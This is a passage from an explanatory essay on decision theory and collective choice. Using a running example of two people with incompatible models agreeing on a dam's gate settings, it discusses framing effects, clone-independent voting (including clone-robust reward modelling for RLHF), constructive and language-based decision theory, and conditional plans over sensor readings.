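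Judging that the versions have similar effects also requires a model, though the model doesn't always have to include the hidden parts. In this second example, Spirtes and Scheines show that statistical methods could discover from records that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, without measurements of HDL or LDL. But these methods rely on general assumptions about how causes produce correlations. If the researchers also assume that there is only one way to change a variable, the methods give the wrong result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1; without that assumption, the result is "can't tell".

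Ana's model may be good enough to show that the engineer's choices don't affect her spring, but it can't show that they don't affect Ben's soil, so each of them has to check the versions separately. If neither finds a difference that matters, they can approve "deploy this policy" and leave the details to the engineer, without agreeing on why the details don't matter.

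## How do the wording and grouping of options change what is chosen?

After Ana and Ben settle which details to leave to the engineer, someone still has to write the ballot. The writer could call the same gate setting "three-quarters open" or "a quarter shut", and could list opening the gate as one option or as several. Both the wording and the grouping can change the result without changing what the program can do.

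### The same treatments in different words

Theories of rational choice normally assume that wording makes no difference. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this assumption invariance, meaning that different representations of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They say it is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it as an axiom.

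People often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each stage, and others read how many had died.

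| | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, alive | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation, alive | 100 | 77 | 22 |
| Surgery, dead | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation, dead | 0 | 23 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of people chose radiation when they read the survival figures, compared with 44% when they read the mortality figures, even though both sets of figures contain the same information. Physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients. Their explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

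McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when people knew it was surgery than when they saw the figures for an unnamed treatment. People may know things about surgery that the figures leave out, so this difference needn't be a mistake. A ballot with only digits would stop names from swaying Ana and Ben, but it would also withhold any information the names would have given them.

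In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the participants told that 200 people would be saved under the certain programme, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 would die under it, 22% did. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated this experiment and twelve others with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The framing effect appeared again but was smaller than in the original.

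### Did the readers think the options were the same?

Replicating the effect confirms that the wording matters but doesn't explain why. David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the two descriptions aren't equivalent, and it makes sense to prefer the certain programme only under the first. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap between the two versions fell from 32 percentage points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even when the descriptions included "exactly".

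Misreading explains much more of the lung cancer result. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, first repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students. Of those who read the survival figures, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% of those who read the mortality figures. But several students complained about the arithmetic. They thought that the 32 deaths after one year did not include the 10 during surgery, and that the 66 after five years did not include either, which would make 108 deaths among 100 patients.

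Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality figures so that they added up, with 10 deaths during surgery, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. Among 90 students who saw figures in this style, 73.3% chose surgery in the survival version and 71.1% in the mortality version. Among another 90 who saw the original wording, the gap remained, with 64.4% choosing surgery in the survival version and 22.2% in the mortality version. In a third study, which used only mortality figures, just over half of those who saw the original wording said the numbers were wrong. Many who chose radiation cited its long-term results, which are worse than those of surgery. Macchi and Zulato admit that people may have thought of these reasons only after choosing.

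The two experiments therefore give different kinds of evidence against invariance. In the disease problem, people's choices changed even when the wording excluded the obvious misreading. In the lung cancer problem, many people seem to have believed that they were comparing different treatments, which would give them no reason to choose the same way both times. To call a changed preference irrational, an experimenter must first show that the chooser thought the two descriptions were equivalent. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) makes a similar point by defining equivalence relative to a person's theory of the world.

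### Splitting one decision into two

Dividing a decision into parts can also lead people to choose something they would reject if they saw the whole decision. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750.

Most people (73%) chose both of the popular options, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the two unpopular options, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

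Ana and Ben could make the same mistake if they voted on the morning and evening settings separately. They might approve a pair of settings that they both like less than another pair, because neither ballot would list pairs.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The way a list divides the possibilities can also distort predictions about what people will choose. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, because they find the two equally attractive. A common rule gives each option a share in proportion to its attractiveness:

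$$P(x)=\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y}v(y)}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the attractiveness of option $x$, and the sum covers every option on the list. If the car and the bus each have a value of 1, each gets a share of 1/2. Suppose the bus company paints half of its red buses blue, and someone lists the red bus and the blue bus separately. All three options have a value of 1, so the rule gives each 1/3. The buses' combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the rule predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus after the repainting. A sensible prediction would be 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each colour of bus.

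The rule fails because it keeps the ratio between the car and the red bus the same whatever else is on the list. That may be reasonable if the new option is a train that attracts drivers and bus passengers equally. It may also be partly right for the blue buses if they leave half an hour later than the red ones, since some drivers might find the later time convenient. Deciding how to count the buses requires knowing which differences between them matter to commuters.

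### How a longer list can change the winner

Suppose 100 people in the valley vote on whether to open the gate tomorrow, and 60 of them want it open. If the ballot offers "open" and "keep shut", "open" wins 60 to 40. But if it offers "open at dawn", "open at dusk" and "keep shut", the 60 might split into 35 for dawn and 25 for dusk. Under plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, "keep shut" would then win with 40.

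In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a requirement that rules out this kind of result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, restate it for voters who rank all the options. A set of options are clones if no voter ranks an option from outside the set between two of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a particular option outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins.

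Suppose the 60 voters rank both ways of opening the gate above keeping it shut, and the other 40 rank both below. Then dawn and dusk are clones. Under plurality voting, keeping the gate shut wins when dawn and dusk are both on the ballot, but dawn wins 60 to 40 if we remove dusk, so plurality voting isn't independent of clones. Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones. In this example, it drops dusk, which has the fewest first choices, and passes those 25 votes to the voters' next choice, dawn, which then wins with 60.

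Tideman's definition identifies clones from the voters' rankings, so nobody has to say in advance which options are alike. But one unusual voter can stop it from applying. Suppose one of the 25 fishes in the mornings and would rather keep the gate shut than open it at dawn. That voter ranks "keep shut" between dusk and dawn, so dusk and dawn are no longer clones, although the other 99 rankings have not changed. Someone who thinks a voting rule should still treat them as near-copies has to judge how alike options must be to count.

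If all 25 people who chose dusk liked to fish in the mornings, merging the two options would be wrong. They would rather keep the gate shut than open it at dawn, so shut would beat dawn by 65 to 35, and saying that 60 people simply "want the gate opened" would be misleading. The complaint that the longer ballot split a majority therefore holds only if dawn and dusk are two versions of one option.

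### Near-copies in AI training data

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their comparisons to fit a reward function, which scores answers. Developers then train the model to give answers that score well. Procaccia and colleagues show that a standard version of this algorithm is sensitive to clones. The algorithm ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates, so it resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that isn't independent of clones.

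In the proof, three types of people compare answers a, b and c. The table gives the probability that the answer in each row beats the answer in each column. An answer's score is the sum of its row, counting its comparison with itself as 0.50.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Score | Score with c listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
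| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer a has the highest score at first. Adding an exact copy of c gives every answer one more comparison. Since b usually beats c and a usually loses to it, b overtakes a, though nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested near-copies, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of reader with different tastes. When the descriptions focused on food, art or romance, the standard method gave romance the highest average score. When the researchers added descriptions about restaurants, which were similar to the food ones, art came first instead. The researchers caution that the test doesn't show how common near-copies are in real training data.

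Their solution gives less weight to answers that resemble others. It treats every possible answer as a point in a space, and weights each answer in the data by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose the space is a square with answers at three of its corners. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of one of the 0.375 answers, the pair has a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. With this method, the scores in the Paris test stayed roughly the same when the near-copies were added.

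To use this method, someone has to choose the space of possible answers and a way to measure distance within it. They also have to decide what counts as one alternative, which Procaccia and colleagues note could be an answer, a question paired with an answer, or the language model that wrote the answer. The method's guarantee also assumes that answers a short distance apart have similar value for every person. The assumption fails if the distance measure ignores a difference that someone cares about.

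At the dam, the obvious measure of similarity would be the gate's angle, which makes positions 0 and 1 nearly identical. But if Ana believes that the spring recharges only when the gate is fully shut, 0 and 1 are further apart for her than 1 and 9. A measure based on the spring's pressure would reflect this, but Ben would have no reason to accept it.

### Divisions with a history

People don't usually rethink how they divide their options each time they choose. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer sees any significance in the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal.

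Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values still shape this question. The argument starts from evidence that the way people divide things up depends on more than what they currently want. For example, French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often describe the whole movement with one verb. In an experiment where people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it at a change of direction. Divisions that come from language or upbringing can outlast a change of values, partly because revising them takes effort.

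Aronowitz concludes that Masha's divisions are part of what she values, not just a reflection of it, and that she is ambivalent about her old religion. Aronowitz accepts that divisions only reflect values in the case of a robot whose designer first decides to reward it for escaping from a maze and then picks the most useful way for it to represent the maze. Anyone who knew the robot's rewards, abilities and surroundings could work out why its map was divided as it was. Masha's present desires don't explain her question about lunch in this way.

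The last step is doubtful. Masha's question may be only a habit, like looking for a clock on a wall where it no longer hangs, and Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's past values persist in how they now divide their options. But a habit can still affect a choice. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to buy the windows safest for birds. He compares single and double panes and picks double, which are slightly safer on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he never divides his options by coating, so he doesn't get the safest windows.

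A ballot can have a similar history. Suppose the engineer grouped the gate's settings into "milling" and "not milling" because a mill once stood below the dam. The mill has closed, but Ana and Ben both still use the two groups. The grouping contradicts neither of their models, but it could still lead them to compare the settings by how well they would run a mill that neither of them cares about.

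The philosopher Frederic Schick (2003) holds more generally that beliefs and desires aren't enough to explain a choice, which also depends on how the person understands the problem and which aspects of the options they notice. Suppose Ben knows that a low setting would protect the meadow but leave a neighbour's pond dry, and he wants to avoid harming either. With the same beliefs and desires, he might vote for the low setting if he thinks of it as protecting the meadow, and against it if he thinks of it as taking the neighbour's water.

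### Which descriptions are equivalent?

One might accept all of this as psychology and still say that a rational chooser would treat equivalent descriptions alike. Tversky and Kahneman agree that invariance is a requirement of rationality, even though people violate it. In Jeffrey's decision theory, dividing a proposition more finely can't change its value. If $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the different ways in which $A$ could be true, then

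$$V(A)=\sum_{i}P(A_i\mid A)\,V(A_i)$$

Suppose Ben gives clogged soil a probability of 0.2, and thinks that setting the gate to 7 is worth −10 if the soil is clogged and 5 if it isn't. The setting is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2. If he splits clogged soil into soil clogged by silt, with probability 0.15, and soil clogged by leaves, with probability 0.05, the total is still 2. He would get a different answer only if the longer list led him to change his probabilities, for example by giving every item an equal share. Aronowitz grants that the argument about Masha concerns people with limited time and memory, not ideal agents.

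This is a good reply for a single chooser, who has one set of beliefs about which descriptions are equivalent. But two people could both obey invariance perfectly and still disagree about which descriptions are equivalent.

| Two descriptions | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| "Open from six to eight" and "open at six for two hours" | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| "Set the gate to 4" and "set the gate to 5" | Equivalent, because the spring compensates | Different |
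| "Keep the gate below 3" and "keep the meadow dry" | Different, because the spring causes the floods | Equivalent |
| "Set the gate to 7" and "ease the pressure on the spring" | Equivalent | Can't compare them, because there is no spring |

Ana and Ben agree about the first pair because the equivalence depends only on the clock, which both their models contain. They disagree about the others because they believe different things about the valley. Ana might remove position 5 from the ballot as a duplicate, and Ben would then lose an option he cares about. If Ben replaced "keep the gate below 3" with "keep the meadow dry", Ana would think he had changed the question.

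Ana and Ben could avoid this by merging two options only when both consider them equivalent. The ballot would then keep every distinction either of them makes, and a voting rule that is independent of clones could handle options that look like duplicates to only one side. Suppose 60 people in the valley share Ana's model and want a moderate release. They see no difference between 4 and 5, so 32 happen to rank 4 first and 28 rank 5 first, and all of them put 7 last. The other 40 share Ben's model and rank 7 first, then 4, then 5. Position 7 would win under plurality voting. Under instant-runoff voting, 5 is eliminated and 4 wins with 60 votes, without Ben's side having to accept that 4 and 5 are the same.

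The guarantee no longer holds if some of Ben's side rank 7 between 4 and 5. Keeping every distinction is also practical only when the list is short. Ten gate positions are few enough, but a full day's settings are too many.

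## Can parties share options as uninterpreted text?

Ana and Ben disagree about which lines on the ballot mean the same thing, but they can both read the lines. They might therefore share only the text and each keep a private view of what it means. In the most exact version of this idea, by Blume and colleagues, people rank strings of symbols instead of Savage's functions from states to outcomes. Blume and colleagues developed the theory because they suspected that people who face complicated decisions often have no list of states in mind.

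### Options written as programs

The theory starts from two lists. Primitive choices are things the chooser can do, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" or, at the dam, "send 7". Primitive tests are statements that are true or false, such as "the gauge reads above 200". Longer tests are built from these with "and" and "not". If $t$ is a test and $a$ and $b$ are choices, then "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$" is also a choice. Since $a$ and $b$ may contain tests of their own, a few tests and choices can make long programs. A short program for the dam is "if the gauge reads above 200 then send 7 else send 0".

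So far this is only text. To interpret it, a person needs a set of states and a set of outcomes. They also need a set $\pi(t)$ of the states in which each test $t$ is true, and a function $\rho(a)$ that gives the outcome of each primitive choice $a$ in each state. The meaning of every longer program then follows from the rule

$$\rho(\text{if } t \text{ then } a \text{ else } b)(s)=\begin{cases}\rho(a)(s)&\text{if } s\in\pi(t)\\ \rho(b)(s)&\text{if } s\notin\pi(t).\end{cases}$$

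An interpreted program is therefore a Savage act. But two people can interpret the same program using different states and outcomes, and neither has to know the other's.

Suppose Ana is sure that a reading above 200 means the spring is strong. She thinks a strong spring will crack the rock unless the gate opens wide, and a weak one recharges only when the gate is shut. Ben is sure that the same reading means the soil is draining well into the river. He thinks a large release washes silt out of soil that drains, but floods the meadow if the soil is clogged.

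| Gauge | Digit | Result in Ana's model | Result in Ben's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 200 | 7 | Pressure eases | Silt washes out |
| Above 200 | 0 | Rock cracks | Silt settles |
| 200 or below | 7 | Spring runs low | Meadow floods |
| 200 or below | 0 | Spring recharges | Meadow stays dry |

Ana interprets the program as easing the pressure when the reading is high and recharging the spring when the reading is low. Ben interprets the program as clearing the soil when the reading is high and keeping the meadow dry when the reading is low. Their interpretations have no outcome in common, although they read the same nine words and three numbers.

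### From a ranking to an expected utility

With one test and two digits, there are four programs that differ in what they send. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 30% chance to a reading above 200 and count the better result in each situation as 1 and the worse as 0. Then they value the programs equally.

| Program | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Send 7 above 200, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
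| Always send 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always send 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Send 0 above 200, otherwise 7 | 0 | 0 |

Blume and colleagues start from a ranking of the programs, without assuming any of these numbers, and ask what conditions the ranking must meet for such numbers to exist. The main condition is an axiom called cancellation. It concerns two equally long lists of programs, paired off in order. Suppose that, whichever tests turn out to be true, the programs on both lists send each digit the same number of times. If Ana likes each program on the first list, leaving aside the last, at least as much as its partner, then she must like the last program on the second list at least as much as the last program on the first.

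For example, let the first list be "always send 0" and "always send 7", and let the second be "send 0 above 200, otherwise 7" and "send 7 above 200, otherwise 0". Whatever the gauge reads, one program in each list sends 0 and the other sends 7. Ana prefers "always send 0" to "send 0 above 200, otherwise 7", so the axiom requires her to like "send 7 above 200, otherwise 0" at least as much as "always send 7", and she does. The two programs in each comparison differ only in what they send when the reading is low. Here, the axiom requires that her preference between 0 and 7 at a low reading not depend on what the program would have sent at a high one.

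Cancellation also rules out cycles, such as preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. It is stronger than these two requirements together, since Blume and colleagues construct a ranking of nine acts that satisfies both but violates cancellation.

Their representation theorem shows that if someone can compare every pair of programs and the ranking satisfies cancellation, then there are states, outcomes, an interpretation, a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome such that the person ranks the programs by expected utility. The converse also holds. The states and outcomes therefore come from the theorem, as the probabilities and utilities do, and nobody has to supply them at the start.

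If a person can't compare some of the programs, representing their preferences requires a slightly stronger axiom and a more complicated representation with several combinations of probabilities and utilities. The person ranks one program at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every combination. Ana could then leave two programs unranked because she has no idea how a new kind of gate setting would affect the spring.

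In the dam case, we learn very little about the valley from the theorem. When a person's ranking is complete, the states can be the possible combinations of test results, which here are "above 200" and "200 or below". We need only two outcomes, which we can call "good" and "bad". Any probability below one half for a reading above 200 then reproduces the ranking in the table. This representation includes neither a spring nor soil, and it fits Ana and Ben equally well.

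Ana's model of the spring also represents her ranking of the four programs, but so does Ben's model of the soil. Someone who knew only her ranking couldn't tell which of the two models she holds. Blume and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they note that decision theorists don't offer such representations as descriptions of how people think.

### Framing as a missing equivalence

Blume and colleagues define a person's theory as the set of tests that the person takes to be true in every state. Suppose a red lamp at the dam lights up exactly when the gauge reads above 200. Ana knows this, so her theory contains "the lamp is lit if and only if the gauge reads above 200". Cancellation requires her to be indifferent between "if the gauge reads above 200 then send 7 else send 0" and "if the lamp is lit then send 7 else send 0". Ben has never noticed the lamp, so he can prefer one of these programs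 to the other and still satisfy the axiom.

Blume and colleagues explain framing effects in the same way. In the choice between surgery and radiation, they write $L_i(k)$ for the test that $k$ out of 100 patients are alive after $i$ years, and $D_i(k)$ for the test that $k$ are dead. To a reader who knows only the symbols, these are unrelated. A person whose choice changes with the wording lacks the equivalence

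$$L_i(k)\Leftrightarrow D_i(100-k).$$

If the person's theory contained it, they would have to choose the same treatment both times. Blume and colleagues similarly interpret an insurance experiment by Johnson and colleagues. People would pay more for a policy covering a hospital stay for any disease than for one covering a stay for any reason, even though any reason includes any disease.

A theory can even lack some logical truths. Most people wouldn't see at a glance that "($t_1$ and $t_2$) or $t_3$" is equivalent to "not ((not $t_1$ and not $t_3$) or (not $t_2$ and not $t_3$))". Blume and colleagues show that their results still hold, with small changes, for someone who treats these as different tests. Ana and Ben could therefore share a text even if they disagreed about what follows from it.

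The explanation works well for those of Macchi and Zulato's students who misread the mortality figures, since they didn't see that the two descriptions were equivalent. It is less informative about someone who would immediately accept the equivalence if asked, but whose choice still changes with the wording. Saying that this person's theory lacks the equivalence only repeats that they treated the two descriptions differently.

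Theories also leave out part of what Ana and Ben disagree about. A theory contains tests but not choices, so it can't include Ana's belief that "send 4" and "send 5" have the same result. That belief appears only as indifference in her ranking. Ben could discover her indifference by asking her to rank the two, without hearing about the spring, but he couldn't tell whether she thought the results were the same or different but equally good.

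### Fixing more of the meaning

Billot and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Expected utility without parsimony*, leave less of the meaning private by fixing the states and outcomes in advance. As Blume and colleagues describe the model, people differ only in how they interpret each available act as a function from those states to those outcomes. A person's preferences fit expected utility for events on which their knowledge and beliefs agree, but may not for other events. To use the model, Ana and Ben would first need a common set of states. If it included the pressure of the spring, Ben would have to reason about something he doesn't believe in.

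*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) keeps the states private but gives the primitive choices some content. Each choice has the form $do(\varphi)$, which means "make the sentence $\varphi$ true". A policy-maker considering raising the minimum wage to $15 compares $do(\text{the minimum wage is \$15})$ with $do(\text{true})$, which amounts to doing nothing. People may disagree about whether businesses would close as a result, but all agree that the action leads to a minimum wage of $15.

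The sentence doesn't settle everything else about the resulting state. Bjorndahl and Halpern fill in the rest with a selection function $c$, an idea that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced to explain sentences such as "if it had rained, the match would have been cancelled". For a starting state $\omega$, the function picks the closest state in which $\varphi$ is true, and the action leads there:

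$$do(\varphi)(\omega)=c(\omega,\varphi).$$

What counts as closest depends on the person. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that someone whose preferences satisfy cancellation and three further axioms acts as if they first made each vague action definite in this way and then maximized expected utility. So their judgement of closeness, like their probabilities and utilities, can be derived from their preference ranking.

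Suppose Ben and a neighbour both value an open gate at 5 if the motor turned it slowly, and at −10 if the motor turned it fast and stirred up silt. Leaving the gate alone is worth 0. Ben thinks the motor turned the gate slowly in the closest state where the gate is at 7, but the neighbour thinks the motor turned it fast. "Make it true that the gate is at 7" is then worth 5 to Ben and −10 to the neighbour. Bjorndahl and Halpern mention cases like this as a topic for later work. They describe the two people as having the same values and the same beliefs about how likely uncertain events are.

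This is true only in a narrow sense of "beliefs". The two people give the same probabilities to the states the valley might be in now, but they disagree about what would happen if somebody carried out the instruction. Most people would call that a difference of belief. Critch and Russell, for instance, treat each principal's view of how states change as part of its private beliefs.

One of the further axioms is also quite demanding. In a fully described situation, making "A or B" true must be exactly as good as making A true or as making B true. Suppose position 4 is worth 10 to Ben and position 5 is worth 0, and he expects the engineer to toss a coin if told to put the gate "at 4 or 5". The instruction is then worth 5 to him, which matches neither position. He can satisfy the axiom only if his language has a test for how the coin will land.

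For Ana and Ben, the most useful feature of this approach is that $\varphi$ gives them something they must agree on. Both have a gate in their models, so they must agree that "make it true that the gate is at 7" leads to a gate at 7, whatever else it leads to. But the same feature means that Ben can't interpret "make it true that the spring is charged", because none of his states satisfies "the spring is charged".

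### States built from actions

Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, builds the states from a shared list of actions and a shared list of consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to every action. For two digits, and with "flood" and "no flood" as the consequences, there are $2^2=4$ states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send 7 | Flood | Flood | No flood | No flood |
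| Send 0 | Flood | No flood | Flood | No flood |

Ana thinks the spring causes floods whatever the gate does, so for her only states 1 and 4 are possible. Ben thinks that sending 7 floods the meadow if the soil is clogged and that sending 0 never does, so for him only states 2 and 4 are possible. They can express part of their disagreement by crossing out different columns, without mentioning springs or soil.

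Karni gives a similar table for an example from the economist Robert Aumann's 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife is ill and may have an operation. There are two actions, to operate or not, and two consequences, that she lives or dies, so there are again four states. If he believes that she can't survive without the operation, he rules out the two states in which she would live without it.

The tables grow quickly. Ten digits and two consequences give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states. If the consequences are the 256 levels of the gauge, there are $256^{10}$ states, or about $10^{24}$. Nobody could find out which state is the true one, because the program sends only one digit at a time. If it sends 7 and the meadow floods, Ana and Ben know they are in state 1 or state 2, but not what would have happened if it had sent 0.

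The method also needs agreed consequences, which is a greater difficulty for Ana. Karni requires consequences to be observable, meaning that independent observers can agree on what happened, so that people can settle bets on them. The pressure of the spring doesn't qualify. Karni also counts two background conditions as the same state if every action has the same consequences in both. A strong spring and a weak one are therefore the same state unless the difference affects an agreed consequence, such as a flood. That is acceptable if Ana cares about the spring only because it causes floods, but not if she wants it charged for its own sake.

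Ana could get part of what she wants by drilling a borehole. Karni treats taking a measurement as an action, so Ana could add "lower a pressure meter into the hole" to the actions and the meter's readings to the consequences. Ben could accept the readings without believing that they came from a spring. But the readings wouldn't capture everything Ana cares about if she prefers a charged spring with a broken meter to an empty spring with a good reading.

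Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, points out another problem with such tables. Savage's theory requires people to rank every function from states to consequences, and with four states and two consequences there are 16. One of these assigns "no flood" to all four states, but nobody could carry out that act, because in state 1 the meadow floods whichever digit the program sends. Only 4 of the 16 assign to every state a consequence that some available action would produce there. Blume and colleagues avoid this problem because their theorem requires preferences only over programs, and the collection of programs can be small.

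### How little a ranking reveals

Blume and colleagues show that people can write options down, and have orderly preferences about them, without a common set of states. In their example, one investor judges the company Alphabet by its price/earnings ratio, and another by astrological tables. Even if neither understands the other's method, they can trade as long as both have "buy 100 shares of Alphabet" and "sell 100 shares of Alphabet" among their primitive choices.

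Ana and Ben could even bargain this way. In a second version of the language, a program can also choose at random, as in "send 7 with probability 0.4, otherwise send 0". If a person can rank all such programs, and the ranking satisfies versions of cancellation and continuity, then the ranking determines the expected utility of every program, except for the choice of zero and unit. Ana and Ben could then look for a Pareto-optimal program without either having to reveal what they expected any program to do.

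But the existence of these utilities is weak evidence about what is in anyone's model. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, considers a researcher who finds that someone's choices violate expected utility. The researcher had to assume a set of states to reach this conclusion, and the same choices might fit the theory with different states. Grabiszewski keeps the consequences fixed and proves that a suitable set of states and probabilities exists under four conditions:

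- There are finitely many options and consequences.
- The person can rank all the options, without cycles.
- For each consequence, there is an option that is certain to produce it.
- If the best and worst possible consequences of an option differ in value, the person ranks the option strictly between them.

The proof assigns each option probabilities over its possible consequences that give the option the right expected utility. It then defines each state as a list of one consequence for every option, as Karni does, and multiplies the probabilities of those consequences to get the probability of the state.

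An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows how much freedom this allows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on green, but also prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours can explain both preferences. But suppose, as in Schipper's version, that a person imagines 30 balls of each colour plus a brown ball that somehow pays out on "red" and on "green or blue" but not on the other two bets. The bets on red and green are then worth about $34 and $33, and those on "green or blue" and "red or blue" about $67 and $66, so both preferences fit the theory.

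The brown ball is far-fetched, but those two choices can't rule it out. Grabiszewski concludes that a researcher would need a larger experiment, with further bets that exclude the invented state. Blume and colleagues conclude more broadly that the existence of an expected-utility representation has little empirical content. The content comes from what the states and outcomes mean.

Their theorem leaves both the outcomes and the states open. If the ballot contains only the ten digits and no tests, the cancellation axiom only rules out cycles, so every orderly ranking of the digits has an expected-utility representation. Adding tests makes the axiom more demanding, but it still applies to each person's ranking separately, so it doesn't connect Ana's interpretation to Ben's, or either interpretation to the dam.

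Suppose the river has two dams, and the ballot doesn't specify which one the program controls. Ana reads "send 7" as an instruction to the upper gate, and Ben reads it as an instruction to the lower gate. Their rankings both satisfy cancellation and may even be identical, but they are about different gates. The investors don't have this problem because a stock exchange and a share register determine what changes hands when someone buys 100 shares of Alphabet. Schwarz's robot had wiring that connected its primitive options to its motors, but Ana and Ben have only the text. They could add "at the upper dam", but they would then need to know that they both understood "upper" the same way. They could check this most easily by walking to the river and pointing at a gate.

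## What does a conditional plan assume about observations?

A conditional plan such as "if the river is in flood, send 0; otherwise send 7" refers to floods that haven't happened yet. Ana and Ben can point at the gate to check that they mean the same one, but they can't point at future floods. To carry out the plan, the program needs a rule, not supplied by the words on the ballot, for which gauge readings count as a flood and therefore for when two readings count as the same observation.

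Suppose for simplicity that the program can send only 0 or 7 and responds only to the latest reading. Sorting the 256 readings into "flood" and "normal" then cuts the number of possible policies from $2^{256}$ to four, much as sorting ten digits into "low" and "high" did earlier.

Ana, who looks for a surge from the spring, counts readings of 140 or more as a flood. Ben, who looks for saturated ground, counts only readings of 160 or more. When they both vote for the plan, they agree on its wording but endorse different policies. For the 20 readings from 140 to 159, Ana's policy shuts the gate and Ben's keeps it at 7.

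If the river spends 3% of the year in that range, the two policies send different digits for about 263 hours a year, and Ana and Ben will soon notice. But if every storm takes the river straight from below 140 to above 160, they could run the dam together for years without noticing that their policies differ.

### Writing the plan in gauge readings

Ana and Ben could avoid the word "flood" by listing the digit for each reading. Ana's policy would be 140 sevens followed by 116 zeros, and Ben's would be 160 sevens followed by 96 zeros. These strings are short enough to compare directly, and they differ in 20 places. Ana and Ben would no longer have to argue about the word, but they would still have to bargain over those 20 digits.

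The method becomes impractical once the program responds to more than the latest reading. By the last hour of a day, there are $256^{24}$ possible histories of readings, or about $6\times10^{57}$, and a full policy needs a digit for each. If each reading is only "flood" or "normal", there are $2^{24}$ histories, or about 17 million. Anyone who wants a policy for a whole day therefore has to group the histories, for example by whether the river has been rising for three hours, and then decide whether readings of 150, 151 and 151 count as rising.

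Even the short list has entries that nobody can fill in from experience. If the gauge has never read above 210, Ana and Ben have to choose the last 45 digits by analogy with lower readings. Ana may expect a reading of 255 to mean an enormous surge and choose 0. Ben may think the gauge is more likely to have short-circuited and choose 7.

The readings also group different events together. If each level covers 2 centimetres of water, the gauge gives the same reading at both ends of that range, and it may also give that reading when ice is holding up its float. A policy written in terms of readings must send the same digit in all these cases. The engineer who chose the gauge decided on this grouping, and Ana and Ben accept it when they write their plan in terms of the gauge's readings.

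### Why past cases don't settle the next one

Suppose the program has always shut the gate at readings of 140 or more, which correspond to water at least 2.8 metres deep. On 1 January, the engineer moves the gauge, so that the same depth now gives a reading 20 levels higher. The program could keep shutting the gate at 140, or it could keep shutting it at 2.8 metres, which is now 160. Both rules fit everything it has done so far.

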